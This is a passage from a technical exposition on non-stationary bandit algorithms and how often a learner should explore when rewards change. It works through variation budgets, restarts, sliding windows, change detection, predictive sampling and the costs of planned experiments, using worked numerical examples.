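Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal when B = (T√K/V)^(2/3), and each is then (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For two arms and a million steps, this gives:

| | V = 10 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per block | 2,714 | 126 |
| Number of blocks | 368 | 7,937 |
| Regret | 27,000 | 126,000 |
| Regret per step | 0.027 | 0.126 |

These figures omit constants, so they show how regret scales but not how large it is. A hundred times as much change multiplies the regret by about 4.6.

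Besbes and colleagues' own version, Rexp3, restarts an algorithm called Exp3. Exp3 favors arms that have done well but picks an arm completely at random in a fixed share of steps. Their formula sets that share at about 1.8 percent when V is 10 and 8.5 percent when V is 1,000. With two arms, half of these random picks land on the arm the algorithm already favors.

The designer has to choose the block length in advance, and a wrong guess about V can lose a lot of reward. If V is 10 but the designer prepares for 1,000, the blocks are too short and the reward lost to relearning is 126,000 instead of 27,000. Underestimating V is worse. With blocks of 2,714 steps and a V of 1,000, the bound on the reward lost to drift exceeds the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing.

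Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 on two arms that alternated as the better choice. With V fixed at 3 and horizons of up to 40,000 steps, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. When they let V grow as √T, the fitted exponent was 0.92, above the predicted 0.83, perhaps because the horizons were too short for the predicted rate to appear.

### Why every method has to keep testing

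Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.5 and arm B gives 0.4, and a learner stops testing B. If B's average reward then rises to 0.6, the learner loses an average of 0.1 in every remaining step. The rise uses only 0.2 of the variation budget, but the total regret is proportional to the number of steps left.

Testing an inferior arm occasionally may not be enough when the environment can change. The best algorithms for a fixed environment test inferior arms less and less often, so their regret over T rounds grows only like log T. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove that any such algorithm can have regret of order T/log T once abrupt changes are possible.

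The logarithm of a million is about 14. A learner that tests B 14 times in a million steps leaves at least one gap of roughly 70,000 steps or more between tests, and B could be the better arm for that whole gap without the learner noticing. A thousand evenly spaced tests would shorten the gaps to 1,000 steps. With many more tests than that, the learner would lose more reward by testing than it might save by catching changes. About √T tests balance these two losses, and Garivier and Moulines prove that no policy can guarantee regret of a smaller order than √T when there are abrupt changes.

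Besbes and colleagues prove a higher lower bound for the variation budget. They divide the horizon into blocks. In each block, one arm has a mean slightly above 0.5, and all the others have a mean of exactly 0.5. They pick the better arm at random at the start of every block, so nothing the learner knows from earlier blocks helps.

With two arms, a million steps and V at 10, the blocks last 2,714 steps and the good arm has an average reward of 0.527. Even if a learner splits a whole block evenly between the arms, the difference between them is only about 1.4 standard errors. By the time it has a fair idea which arm is better, the next block begins. Picking at random would lose about 13,600 here, and every policy must lose at least some fixed fraction of that. In general, the unavoidable loss is of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which Rexp3 matches apart from a factor that depends on log K.

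In a fixed world the corresponding rate is √(KT), or about 1,400 in this example, so even a small budget makes the problem much harder. If V grows in proportion to T, the regret does too, and no method's average loss per step falls to zero.

All of this concerns worst cases. A Bayesian who knows how the rewards drift and discounts later rewards may want to explore less when the rewards change faster.

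### A few jumps or a random walk

The worst case for a given budget consists of many changes, each almost too small to detect. A learner can do better if it knows that changes are rare. If the rewards stay fixed within each of M segments, a learner that restarted exactly at each change would lose about √(KT/M) per segment, or √(KMT) in total. With two arms, a million steps and ten segments, the total loss is about 4,500. The nine changes between those segments could use up a variation budget of 9, for which the earlier formula gives a loss of about 26,000.

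The two formulas agree on the worst case. When V is 10, that case has 368 segments, and √(2 × 368 × 1,000,000) is again about 27,000.

Slivkins and Upfal, in *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, study rewards that never settle. Each arm's mean follows a random walk between 0 and 1, with a typical step of σ. As in the Thompson sampling example, the regret per step never falls to zero. Its size depends on what the learner sees:

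| What the learner sees and does | Regret per step | With K = 2 and σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the chosen arm's exact mean, best method | Kσ² | 0.0002 |
| Sees only noisy rewards, the paper's method | at most Kσ | 0.02 |
| Sees only noisy rewards, restarts Exp3 | at most (Kσ)^(2/3) | 0.07 |

These rates leave out constants and logarithms. Slivkins and Upfal prove that no method can beat the first rate. They leave open whether a learner that sees only noisy rewards can beat the second.

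The variation budget is a poor guide here. Over a million steps, two such arms would use a budget of about 11,000, and the worst-case formula then gives a regret of 0.28 per step. Picking arms at random would lose only about 0.17 per step. The budget includes every small step, even though most steps in a random walk cancel out.

The method that observes exact means retests an idle arm once the gap between the current leader and that arm's last observed value is no more than cσ√t, where t is the number of steps since it last tried the arm and c is a constant. With σ at 0.01 and c at 2, it waits 100 steps to retest an arm that was 0.2 behind and 400 steps to retest one that was 0.4 behind. The bonus in Sutton's Dyna-Q+ grew with √n for the same reason.

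Slivkins and Upfal compare a learner that times its exploration this way with one that tries every arm on a fixed schedule and plays the best one in between. The second learner's regret is of order Kσ per step, which in this example is a hundred times as large as the first learner's, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Smooth and bursty demand

Keskin and Zeevi's *Chasing Demand* applies these ideas to a seller whose demand line can change in both intercept and slope. The seller regularly charges two different test prices, because a constant price can't separate intercept from slope.

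Their budget, called Q here, adds up squared changes, so it isn't interchangeable with V. A steady rise of 1 uses 1 unit of either budget, but fifty swings of 0.1 up and back use 10 units of V and only 1 of Q.

If demand changes smoothly, every pricing policy can lose an amount of order Q^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If demand changes in bursts, each of at least some minimum size δ, the seller can keep the loss to order √T × log T. Bursts are easier to handle, even though one can make all of the seller's data worthless at once, because the seller can detect a burst and respond. Gradual changes can add up to a substantial loss while each one stays too small to notice.

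The two cases require different experiments. For smooth changes, the seller tests both prices once every κT^(1/3) periods, where T is the total number of periods and κ is a constant, and estimates demand only from the tests in a moving window. If κ is 2 and T is a million, the seller runs two tests every 200 periods and uses those from the last 40,000 periods. Tests then take up 1 percent of all periods, and each estimate uses about 400 tests.

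For bursty changes, the seller runs a longer series of tests at the start of each cycle of about √T periods. It compares average sales at each test price with those in earlier cycles. If the averages differ by more than a set threshold, the seller discards the old data. Otherwise it keeps all the data since the threshold was last exceeded.

The advantage of bursts is clear only over long horizons. Ignoring constants, the formulas for a million periods and Q = 1 give 10,000 for smooth change and about 13,800 for bursts. For a billion periods, they give 1,000,000 and about 655,000. The constant in the bursty case also grows like 1/δ² as the smallest burst shrinks.

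The seller can reach the T^(2/3) rate for smooth change without knowing Q, but then the guaranteed loss grows in proportion to Q rather than its cube root. Keskin and Zeevi also suggest estimating how the amount of change grows with the horizon by holding a price constant and measuring how much demand varies from period to period beyond the known noise. In their example, this gives an exponent of 0.505 when the true value is 0.5, but the method would miss changes in intercept and slope that cancel out at that price.

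### Forgetting old results

Rexp3 forgets everything at fixed times. Discounting and sliding windows forget gradually, and Garivier and Moulines analyze both with an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. This rule adds a margin to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. An arm's margin shrinks as the learner collects results for it.

In the ordinary version, the margin of an idle arm grows only with the logarithm of time. If two arms' averages differ by 0.2 and the margin for an arm with n results after t steps is √(0.6 × log t / n), then after a million steps the learner tests the worse arm only about once every 70,000 steps.

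A sliding window counts only the most recent results. As tests of the inferior arm drop out of the window, its margin grows until the learner tries it again. With a window of 1,000 steps and the same gap, the learner spends about 6 percent of its steps on the inferior arm for as long as it runs. If the gap is 0.1, the share rises to about 14 percent. Forgetting leads to more exploration, as it did with Thompson sampling.

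Discounting works in a similar way. Each result loses a fraction d of its weight per step. Apart from constants and logarithms, Garivier and Moulines bound the number of wrong choices by

Td + C/d,

where C is the number of abrupt changes. The first term comes from repeated testing, and the second from the time it takes for old results to fade after a change. They balance at d = √(C/T). With ten changes in a million steps, a result should lose half its weight after about 220 steps. With a thousand changes, it should do so after about 22.

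*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2018) extends the sliding window to linear bandits, in which the rewards of all actions depend on shared parameters.

Keskin and Zeevi simulated a demand line whose slope rose and fell in cycles. Moving windows and gradually decaying weights both lost clearly less than scheduled restarts, because they always kept recent data.

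### Detection and exploration that shrinks

A detection method keeps all its data until a statistical test finds a change, and then restarts. It needs forced exploration, which means trying arms regardless of its current estimates, because a good bandit algorithm soon stops choosing inferior arms and the detector then gets no new data on them.

Many of these methods explore at a constant rate. Suppose a detector needs 50 new results from an arm to notice a change, and the learner spends a share α of its steps testing two arms in turn. It then takes 100/α steps to detect a change. If each test and each step of delay costs at most 1, a million steps with ten changes cost at most

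1,000,000α + 10 × 100/α.

The best α is about 3.2 percent, which gives a delay of about 3,200 steps. If there are a thousand changes instead, they come every 1,000 steps and the detector misses most of them. If there are no changes, the learner still carries out about 32,000 tests.

*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) describes a method that does not require guessing the number of changes. The learner explores often after each alarm and then less and less. When u steps have passed since the last alarm, it uses about α/√u of its steps for tests, where α is now a constant. With α at 1, that share is 10 percent after 100 steps, 1 percent after 10,000 and 0.1 percent after a million.

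Over a segment of length s, this adds up to about 2α√s tests. With M equal segments, the total is 2α√(MT), so exploration automatically adjusts to the number of changes. The delay in detecting a change also grows like √s. Li and colleagues prove that the total regret is of order √(KMT log T), close to the best possible rate.

Changes that come after a long stable period take longer to detect. With two arms and α = 1, a learner that needs 50 new results would take about 12,500 steps to detect a change that came 10,000 steps after the last alarm.

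In simulations of 20,000 steps with five segments, a detector called M-UCB with diminishing exploration had the lowest regret of the methods Li and colleagues compared. They also tried 100 segments of about 200 steps each, which are too short for the theory to apply. The constant-rate methods explored heavily because there were so many changes, but still failed to detect them reliably. So knowing how often the environment changes doesn't help a learner that can't learn fast enough to use that information. Diminishing exploration did better because it wasted fewer steps on tests.

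Some changes don't affect which arm is best. Li and colleagues add a check so that the algorithm ignores an alarm if the same arm still looks best. Their bound then depends on how many times the best arm changes, though the check requires knowing how small the gap between arms can get. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) applies diminishing exploration to restless bandits, like the radio channels described earlier, when their rules can change abruptly.

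The methods differ in what the designer must know about the changes:

| Method | Prior knowledge | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled restarts (Rexp3) | Variation budget | Discards useful data |
| Discounting or sliding window | Number of changes | Keeps testing at the same rate in calm periods |
| Detection with constant exploration (M-UCB) | Number of changes and smallest change | Fails if changes come too close together |
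| Detection with diminishing exploration (M-UCB) | Smallest change | Slow to detect a change after a long calm |
| AdSwitch | None | Very long running time |

AdSwitch gradually eliminates inferior arms but keeps testing them on a schedule. According to *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, it reaches the best possible rate without assuming that changes are large enough to detect. Li and colleagues put its running time at order KT⁴ and couldn't finish simulating it beyond 20,000 steps.

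### Detection Augmented Learning

*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes Detection Augmented Learning, a method that can turn almost any algorithm for fixed rewards into one for changing rewards. The method plays a small set of test actions, runs the chosen algorithm for a while, and repeats. When its detector signals a change in an action's average reward, the method resets the algorithm and clears the detector's records. The share of steps spent on test actions rises with the square root of the number of resets, so more alarms lead to more exploration.

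DAL doesn't have to test every action. In a linear bandit with ten parameters, testing ten suitable actions is enough even if there are a hundred, because any parameter change that affects rewards must change the reward of at least one of the ten. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026, extended version from October 2026) gives another example. If twelve arms form a ring and testing one also reveals its two neighbors' rewards, four tests cover them all.

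The designer doesn't need to know how many changes there will be or when they will happen. But the proof assumes that every change is detectable and that changes are far enough apart. Under these conditions, regret grows roughly like the square root of the product of T and the number of segments.

An earlier method called MASTER also needed no prior knowledge, and restarted when its losses exceeded the theoretical limit for an unchanging environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that MASTER's detector can't trigger unless the horizon is at least 143 billion steps. According to the October paper, an error also invalidates the published proof of MASTER's guarantee.

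In 50,000-step simulations with an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes, DAL did better than its competitors, including some that received information about the changes in advance. Its lead was largest when changes were rare. On nine real datasets, it was best or close to best.

But these simulations provide little evidence about forced exploration. For a linear bandit with ten test actions, the paper's formula puts about 166,000 steps between the first and second rounds of tests, more than three times the length of the simulation. The interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of restarts, so DAL would mostly have run its ten tests right after each restart and seldom or never repeated them before the next. When the number of actions was finite, the detector also monitored the results of the algorithm's own choices, and those results probably triggered most of the alarms. This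 suggests that the separate tests contributed little, though it doesn't show that passive learning is enough, because the algorithms explore too.

In another experiment in the October paper, the detectors received only the results of forced tests. In runs of a million steps with about 16 changes, testing the actions in a fixed order caught 13.1 changes on average, with a mean delay of 7,482 steps. A rule that favored the actions with the most evidence of change caught 13.9, cut the delay to 3,288 steps and reduced regret by 13 percent. In runs of 50,000 steps, the two rules had almost the same regret.

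### Detection against gradual forgetting

Theory suggests that detection should work poorly under gradual drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested this by comparing DAL with WeightUCB on parameters that followed a random walk. WeightUCB gives older results less weight and, in the October version, received the true amount of variation in each run.

DAL had lower regret than WeightUCB when the steps were small, but higher regret when they were large. In the linear model, the order reversed at a maximum step of about 0.1, with the parameters confined to a ball of radius 1. This is fast drift, because at this speed the parameters typically wander a distance equal to the radius in about 140 steps.

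The October paper repeats the test in two logistic models, one with yes-or-no rewards and one with continuous rewards. At the smallest steps, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's in the yes-or-no model and 7.3 times DAL's in the continuous one. In the yes-or-no model, WeightUCB's regret fell below DAL's at a maximum step of about 1, in a ball of radius 3. In the continuous model, it was still 3 to 4 percent higher than DAL's at the largest steps tested.

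Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that when drift is slow, the environment appears fixed over the learner's recent results, so DAL can use all its data until the accumulated change is large enough to trigger a restart. When drift is fast, the data become obsolete before the detector can respond. They offer this only as a likely explanation and have no guarantee for DAL under drift.

The results are consistent with Keskin and Zeevi's lower bound, which applies to the most harmful smooth changes. A slow random walk is usually much less harmful. WeightUCB's tuning may also hurt its performance here, because it is based on the total variation, which includes all the small steps that cancel out, and so makes the learner forget more than it needs to.

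## Does faster change always make exploration more worthwhile?

In the worst-case theory, a learner should test more often when rewards can change more. But faster change also makes test results go out of date sooner, so past a certain speed, exploring is no longer worthwhile. For example, if a product sells well for only a few days at a time, a shop may have to drop it before earning back the cost of trying it.

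### A model with a crossover

A simple illustrative model shows where that point lies. A shop can always sell product A. Product B earns D a day more than A during good spells and at least D a day less during bad ones. Good and bad spells both end at rate h, so each lasts 1/h days on average. Putting B on display costs c. While B is on display, the shop can see whether the spell is good or bad, and it goes back to A as soon as a good spell ends.

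Suppose the shop has just seen B turn bad. After t days without B, the chance that B is good again is

w = (1 − e^(−2ht))/2,

which rises toward 1/2 but never reaches it. B's expected profit therefore stays below A's, and a passive shop sells A forever. It is in the same trap as the radio user who rents a private line. Since B is good half the time, the passive shop loses an average of D/2 a day compared with a shop that always knows B's state.

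If the shop tries B after a long absence, it finds B good with probability 1/2. If B is good, the shop gains D a day for an average of 1/h days, so the expected gain from the test is D/(2h). This exceeds the test's cost, c, if h is below D/(2c). An earlier test is less likely to find B good, so if a very late test isn't worth its cost, no test is.

With D = 1 and c = 5, the cut-off is h = 0.1. Suppose h is 0.01, so that spells last 100 days on average. If the shop tries B whenever t days have passed since it last saw B in a bad spell, its average daily gain over the passive shop is

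(w/h − c) / (t + w/h).

The best wait is about 34 days. By then B is good with probability 0.247, so a test brings in 24.7 on average and costs 5. Over the full cycle of about 59 days, which includes the time spent selling B, the gain averages 0.335 a day. This cuts the daily loss from 0.5 to about 0.165.

| Switching rate h | Average spell (days) | Best wait before a test (days) | Daily loss with testing | Gain over the passive shop |
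|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 318 | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 102 | 0.051 | 0.449 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 34 | 0.165 | 0.335 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 22 | 0.289 | 0.211 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 0.373 | 0.127 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 20 | 0.462 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 or more | 10 or less | never tests | 0.5 | 0 |

The passive shop loses 0.5 a day in every row. When change is slow, a shop that tests can track B almost perfectly and lose little, because the gain from each find outweighs the losses from many failed tests. The passive shop's disadvantage is therefore greatest when change is slow.

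Above h = 0.1, the passive shop still loses 0.5 a day compared with a shop that always knows B's state, but no amount of testing would reduce that loss. A learner can therefore have high dynamic regret without exploring too little, because its environment may change too fast for testing to be worthwhile.

The cut-off depends on the cost of a test as much as on the speed of change. If putting B on display cost 1 instead of 5, testing would pay up to h = 0.5. In the model, the shop can see B's state at once. If B's daily profit were noisy, a test would take several days, and B might switch before the shop had an answer, so the cut-off would be lower.

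### How often to check

As h rises, the best wait in the table shortens to about 19 days, then lengthens, growing without limit as h approaches 0.1. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) proves a similar result in a much more general model, where greater volatility can make a decision-maker check either more or less often.

Barilla's decision-maker acts continuously in a world that switches between two states, and doesn't see the payoffs. It can learn only by buying information, and it chooses when to buy and how much. Each purchase has a fixed cost plus a variable cost that depends on how much certainty the purchase adds. Between purchases, beliefs drift toward the long-run average, just as the shop's belief about B does. Confidence in one state falls from 90 to 80 percent in about 14 days if h is 0.01 in both directions, and in less than a day and a half if h is 0.1.

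Under the optimal policy, the decision-maker eventually either stops buying information or settles into a regular cycle. In the cycle, it buys information whenever its uncertainty reaches a certain level. Each purchase leaves it with one of two fixed degrees of confidence, which determines how long it waits before buying again.

Which form applies can depend on the decision-maker's initial information. Barilla describes "learning traps", in which someone with poor initial information never buys any, but would have kept buying it forever if they had started with better information. One reason is that becoming well informed costs more than staying well informed. Under a common cost measure based on entropy, information that leaves a buyer 90 percent sure which of two states holds costs about twice as much if the buyer starts out 50 percent sure as it does if they start out 80 percent sure.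 In Barilla's portfolio example, initially uninformed investors may hold only the safe asset forever, while informed ones keep paying for research and earn higher returns on risky assets.

Change doesn't get the decision-maker out of this trap, because beliefs drift toward the long-run average and stay there until the next purchase. Even so, the decision-maker is right to stop, as Rothschild's seller is.

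If the fixed cost shrinks to zero, the decision-maker monitors constantly instead of checking at regular intervals. In the long run, it acquires just enough information to keep its confidence from fading, until rare news makes it jump to the other belief. It therefore changes its actions rarely and suddenly, even though it is always learning.

Barilla notes that someone who buys information can learn about an alternative without giving up the current action, whereas the shop has to experiment, taking A off display to learn about B. The similar results suggest that the effect of volatility doesn't depend on this difference. In both cases, information loses value at a rate the learner can't control.

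### Impatience and slow change

The gains in the table are long-run averages, so they don't reflect how long the shop may have to wait for its first find. With h at 0.0001, a product that has just turned bad stays bad for 10,000 days on average, so a shop that plans to close in a year has little reason to test it.

Discounting future profits limits exploration in the same way as fast change. If the shop discounts at rate r, a find is worth D/(h + r) instead of D/h, and some test is worthwhile only if h + r is below D/(2c). A discount rate of 1 percent a day lowers the cut-off for h from 0.1 to 0.09.

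Discounting also changes which environments favor exploration most. When B has just turned bad and the discount rate is 1 percent, the option to test is worth as much to the shop as a steady daily gain of close to zero if h is 0.0001, about 0.02 if h is 0.001, 0.14 if h is 0.01 and 0.01 if h is 0.08. The equivalent gain peaks at an h of about 0.015, so exploration is worth most to an impatient learner at intermediate speeds of change.

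Such a learner can still make more than a negligible number of mistakes when the world hardly ever changes. In *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run*, Rustichini and Wolinsky (1993) study a monopolist who learns about a changing demand curve from its own sales, and compare its optimal policy with that of a monopolist who always knows the curve. They show that even when demand changes at a negligible rate, the two policies differ for a non-negligible share of the time, as long as the seller discounts the future at all.

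The shop model shows how this can happen. At a discount rate of 1 percent and a very low h, a find is worth about 100, so the shop won't pay 5 for a test until the chance of a find is above 5 percent. If B switched a tenth as often, that chance would take ten times as long to reach 5 percent. But B's good spells would also last ten times as long, so the shop would sell the wrong product for the same share of the time.

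As h approaches zero, the share of time the shop sells A while B is better approaches about 1.3 percent if the shop discounts at 1 percent a day, and about 8 percent if it discounts at 5 percent. At 10 percent or more, testing is never worthwhile and the share is one half. The share falls to zero only if the shop doesn't discount.

These mistakes are optimal given the shop's impatience, so they aren't a reason for it to explore more. Even a learner that plans ahead perfectly can therefore track slow change poorly.

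### A seller whose demand keeps switching

In the shop model, the gain from testing falls smoothly to zero as h rises. The change may be more abrupt for a seller who can choose how strongly to experiment. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, study a monopolist who maximizes discounted profit over an infinite future while facing an unknown demand curve that changes at random. They find two very different regimes, and which one applies depends on the discount rate and the rates at which demand switches.

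The seller experiments to an extreme degree and tracks demand well in one regime, but experiments moderately and tracks demand poorly in the other. The optimal policy depends discontinuously on the discount and switching rates, so a tiny change in these rates can make a very different amount of experimentation optimal.

The pricing example of Harrison and colleagues suggests how such a jump can arise. Their seller charges the uninformative price of 1 when it assigns probability two thirds to the flat demand curve and one third to the steep one. Charging 1 + d instead reduces expected revenue by 0.5d² and makes the chances of a sale under the two curves differ by 0.6d. The information from one customer is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, so it scales with d², as the lost revenue does.

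Charging 1.1 instead of 1 costs the seller 1 percent of its expected revenue. Charging 1.2 costs 4 percent but provides about four times as much information. The cost per unit of information is therefore about the same for small and large experiments. If information is worth more than this cost, the seller should move its price as far as possible, and if it is worth less, the seller shouldn't move it. Faster switching and heavier discounting both reduce the value of information, and when that value falls below the cost, the best price jumps from an extreme back to 1. This calculation is only a sketch, because the value of information also depends on how the seller will price later.

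In Keller and Rady's moderate regime, the seller also eventually becomes "trapped" into using only some of the available actions. A version of Harrison and colleagues' example with switching demand has a similar trap. Suppose demand has a 1 percent chance of switching to the other curve after each customer. The seller knows this but still prices myopically. At a belief of two thirds, it charges 1 and learns nothing from the sale. But because demand may have switched, its belief moves to 0.663, and its next price is 0.998.

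So change moves this seller off the uninformative price, but only in one direction. The drift model always pulls the seller's belief toward one half, and when the curves are linear, sales can never move the belief across two thirds. Once the belief is below two thirds, the seller never charges more than 1. Yet the best price is 1.33 whenever demand follows the flat curve, which it does half the time. In those periods, the seller loses at least 6 percent of the available revenue from every customer. Keller and Rady's seller looks ahead, so its trap may work differently.

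### Two firms that learn from price differences

Competing firms can face the same problem. In *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly* (1999), Keller and Rady consider two firms whose customers sometimes see their products as close substitutes and sometimes as very different. The firms learn which is the case from the quantities they sell and from a background signal.

Suppose two cafés both charge 4 for a coffee. Customers might split evenly between them whether or not they see the two as interchangeable, so we learn little from the split. If one charges 3.80 and the other 4.20, many customers will switch to the cheaper one if they see the two as interchangeable, and few will if they don't. We therefore learn more from sales when the prices are further apart.

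When this information has little value, the firms charge the same price as firms that don't look ahead, but when it is valuable enough, they set different prices for a time to learn. Such experiments are most likely when the environment changes fairly often but not too often. The published version, *Price Dispersion and Learning in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly* (Keller and Rady, 2003), describes the price differences as cyclical and most likely when customers' sensitivity to them is moderately variable.

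This result is about how often we would see firms experiment, not how much they gain from it. In the shop model without discounting, a shop with an h of 0.0001 tries B only about once every 626 days, counting the days on which it sells B. At an h of 0.08, it does so about once every 26 days. Yet its gain from testing is more than ten times as large at the lower rate, because when change is slow, the result of one test stays useful for so long that the shop seldom needs another.

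### Durable information

Many bandit algorithms explore whatever they are uncertain about, regardless of how long the information will remain useful. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) show in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* that such algorithms can perform very badly in changing environments. They use "durability of information" to mean the degree to which a reward observed now affects the learner's beliefs about future rewards.

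In their main example, a learner chooses one of two coins to toss at each step and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. At each step, there is a 99 percent chance that a new coin from the bag replaces the second coin. One toss of the second coin reveals which kind it is, but that knowledge is almost worthless by the next step.

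The best policy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents a step. A passive learner does this because the second coin's expected payoff is never much more than 50 cents. Thompson sampling acts on random draws from its beliefs, so it tosses the second coin at least 49.5 percent of the time and earns at most 75 cents a step.

The losses can get much larger. Suppose there are many coins like the second one, but only 1 percent of the coins in the bag land heads. For each of these coins, Thompson sampling has about a 1 percent chance of drawing a value of 1. With 100 of them, it tosses one of them in at least 63 percent of steps, and with 500, in at least 99 percent. With enough coins, it earns at most 2 cents a step, while a passive learner still earns 99 cents. Liu and colleagues prove that in some environments Thompson sampling earns almost nothing while the best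 policy earns almost the maximum.

Liu and colleagues point out that versions of Thompson sampling with sliding windows, discounting or change detection also toss the second coin. These methods improve the learner's estimates of the current rewards, but the learner still tries any arm that might be best right now. The extra exploration that comes with forgetting probably helped in the drifting bandit of Russo and colleagues, but here it only reduces reward.

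Liu and colleagues propose a method called predictive sampling, which makes each choice in three steps:

1. It draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards from the learner's current beliefs.
2. It works out what each arm's expected reward would be now if that future were the true one.
3. It picks the arm with the highest result.

If an arm changes slowly, its future rewards contain a lot of information about its present reward. The result of the second step then varies widely from draw to draw, and the arm sometimes has the highest result. If the arm changes quickly, its future rewards contain little information about its present reward, so the result stays close to the arm's ordinary average. In the two-coin example, the result for the second coin always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, so predictive sampling never tosses it. In an environment that never changes, predictive sampling makes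 the same choices as Thompson sampling.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, predictive sampling beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment they tried. But a variation on the two-coin example shows that it isn't optimal in general. Let q be the chance that a new coin replaces the second one at each step, and suppose the learner hasn't tossed the second coin for a long time. If the sampled future starts with heads, the second coin's estimated chance of heads now is 1 − q/2. The learner tosses it only if this estimate is above 0.99, which requires q to be below 2 percent.

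For a learner that doesn't discount, the second coin is worth trying only if q is below about 1 percent. Compared with tossing the first coin, the learner gains 1 cent for every heads and loses 99 cents on the one tails that ends each trial. If the second coin starts out good, which happens half the time, it lands heads for an average of 2/q tosses. The average gain from heads is therefore 1/q cents per trial, which has to exceed 99 cents. When q is between 1 and 2 percent, predictive sampling still tries the second coin now and then, although the best policy never does.

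### When the learner misjudges the speed of change

To find the right amount of exploration, the learner has to know roughly how fast the environment changes. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund et al., 2023) argues that an agent whose goal is a high average reward over an endless future benefits from learning how its environment changes, but doesn't need to remember everything. The shop model shows why a learner that has stopped exploring can have difficulty learning how its environment changes.

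Suppose the shop believes h is 0.2 when it is really 0.01. It decides no test is worth the cost, and because it never displays B, it never learns how long B's good spells last. It gives up 0.335 a day for as long as it holds this belief.

The opposite mistake is much easier to correct. Suppose the shop believes that h is 0.01 when it is really 0.2, and so tries B after every 34 days without it. B is good in about half of these tests, but the good spells last only five days on average, so the shop loses about 2.5 per test. It will soon notice how short the spells are, because if they lasted 100 days on average, two in a row would both end within ten days less than 1 percent of the time. Finding two good spells takes about four tests, so the shop would discover its mistake after losing roughly 10. It would lose the same amount in about 30 days by wrongly refusing to test.

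## When is a planned experiment worth its cost?

The shop lost little by testing product B too often, because each trial cost only 5. Other trials can cost far more. An order that doesn't sell may spoil, and an operator that tries new orders at a thousand stores can lose money at all of them at once. A planned experiment limits exploration to a declared sample, period and set of actions, and caps its cost in advance.

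### A budget for exploration

Parikh and colleagues compare passive learning, planned experiments and continual exploration by varying a single budget. At each scheduled review, their operator uses its current simulator to calculate the profit it would lose by trying actions that the simulator doesn't recommend, and the budget limits this simulated loss. With a budget of zero, the operator can only keep its original policy or refit the simulator passively. A positive, finite budget allows planned experiments. An unlimited budget allows exploration on every unit for as long as the system runs, as in UCB and Thompson sampling.

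In the earlier simulated example with quiet and busy stores, small orders averaged a profit of 11 and large ones 9 when 25 percent of stores were busy. Suppose the operator picks 50 stores for one day and tosses a coin at each to choose between a small and a large order. The operator expects to place 25 large orders, each earning 2 less on average than a small one, so the experiment's expected cost is 50.

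The real cost depends on what has happened since the operator calibrated the simulator:

- If nothing has changed, the test costs 50 on average, as the simulator predicted.
- If all the busy stores have turned quiet, small orders earn 10 and large ones 4, so the test costs 150.
- If 60 percent of stores are now busy, large orders earn 16 and small ones 12.4, so the test makes an extra 90.

Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss is at most the budget plus an amount that grows with the number of tested units and the simulator's errors, so real losses can exceed the budget. If the simulator is right, the extra amount is zero. The budget is therefore what the operator is prepared to lose at each review to find out that nothing has changed.

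Because the coin toss ignores past sales, the test's raw averages are also unbiased for the stores in the sample and need no reweighting.

### The price of detecting a hidden change

Parikh and colleagues prove that an operator can't detect hidden drift without risking some loss. Suppose the world has either changed or not, and the two cases differ only in the results of actions that the current policy never takes. If the world hasn't changed, each trial of one of these actions loses at least p. The operator has an alarm that goes off by mistake with probability a if the world hasn't changed and misses the change with probability b if it has.

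Imagine running both worlds with the same random draws. The operator's records are identical until it first tries one of the affected actions, so the alarm can behave differently only in runs that include at least one trial. The alarm goes off with probability 1 − b in the changed world and a in the unchanged one. The difference between these, 1 − a − b, can't be larger than the chance of at least one trial. Since each trial costs at least p when nothing has changed, the expected loss in the unchanged world is at least

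p(1 − a − b).

If a trial costs at least 20, an alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 20 percent miss rate must cost at least 20 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 15. The bound falls to zero only if the two error rates add up to 100 percent, as they do for any alarm that uses only on-policy data.

By the same argument, a small budget limits how many hidden changes the operator can detect. If a trial costs 20, a total budget of 6 allows at most a 30 percent chance of running one. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the operator would therefore catch at most 35 percent of hidden changes, however well it analyzed the data.

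The actual cost is usually much higher than this bound, which never exceeds the cost of one trial because it allows for the possibility that one trial is enough. Suppose the untried action was 20 worse than the current one and may now be 10 better, and that single-trial results have a standard deviation of 40. Reaching the same error rates then takes about 11 trials, which cost 220 in total if the action is still 20 worse.

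Whether the trials are worth their cost depends on how likely a change is and how much the operator would gain by finding it. If a shop has 300 days left after the trials, switching to the better action would earn it 3,000. The trials have an 80 percent chance of finding the change, so, ignoring false alarms, they are worthwhile if the chance of a change is above about 8 percent. A chain of 100 such shops could run the trials at one shop and use the result at all 100, which would lower that threshold to about 0.1 percent.

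### Two cases in which a test can pay

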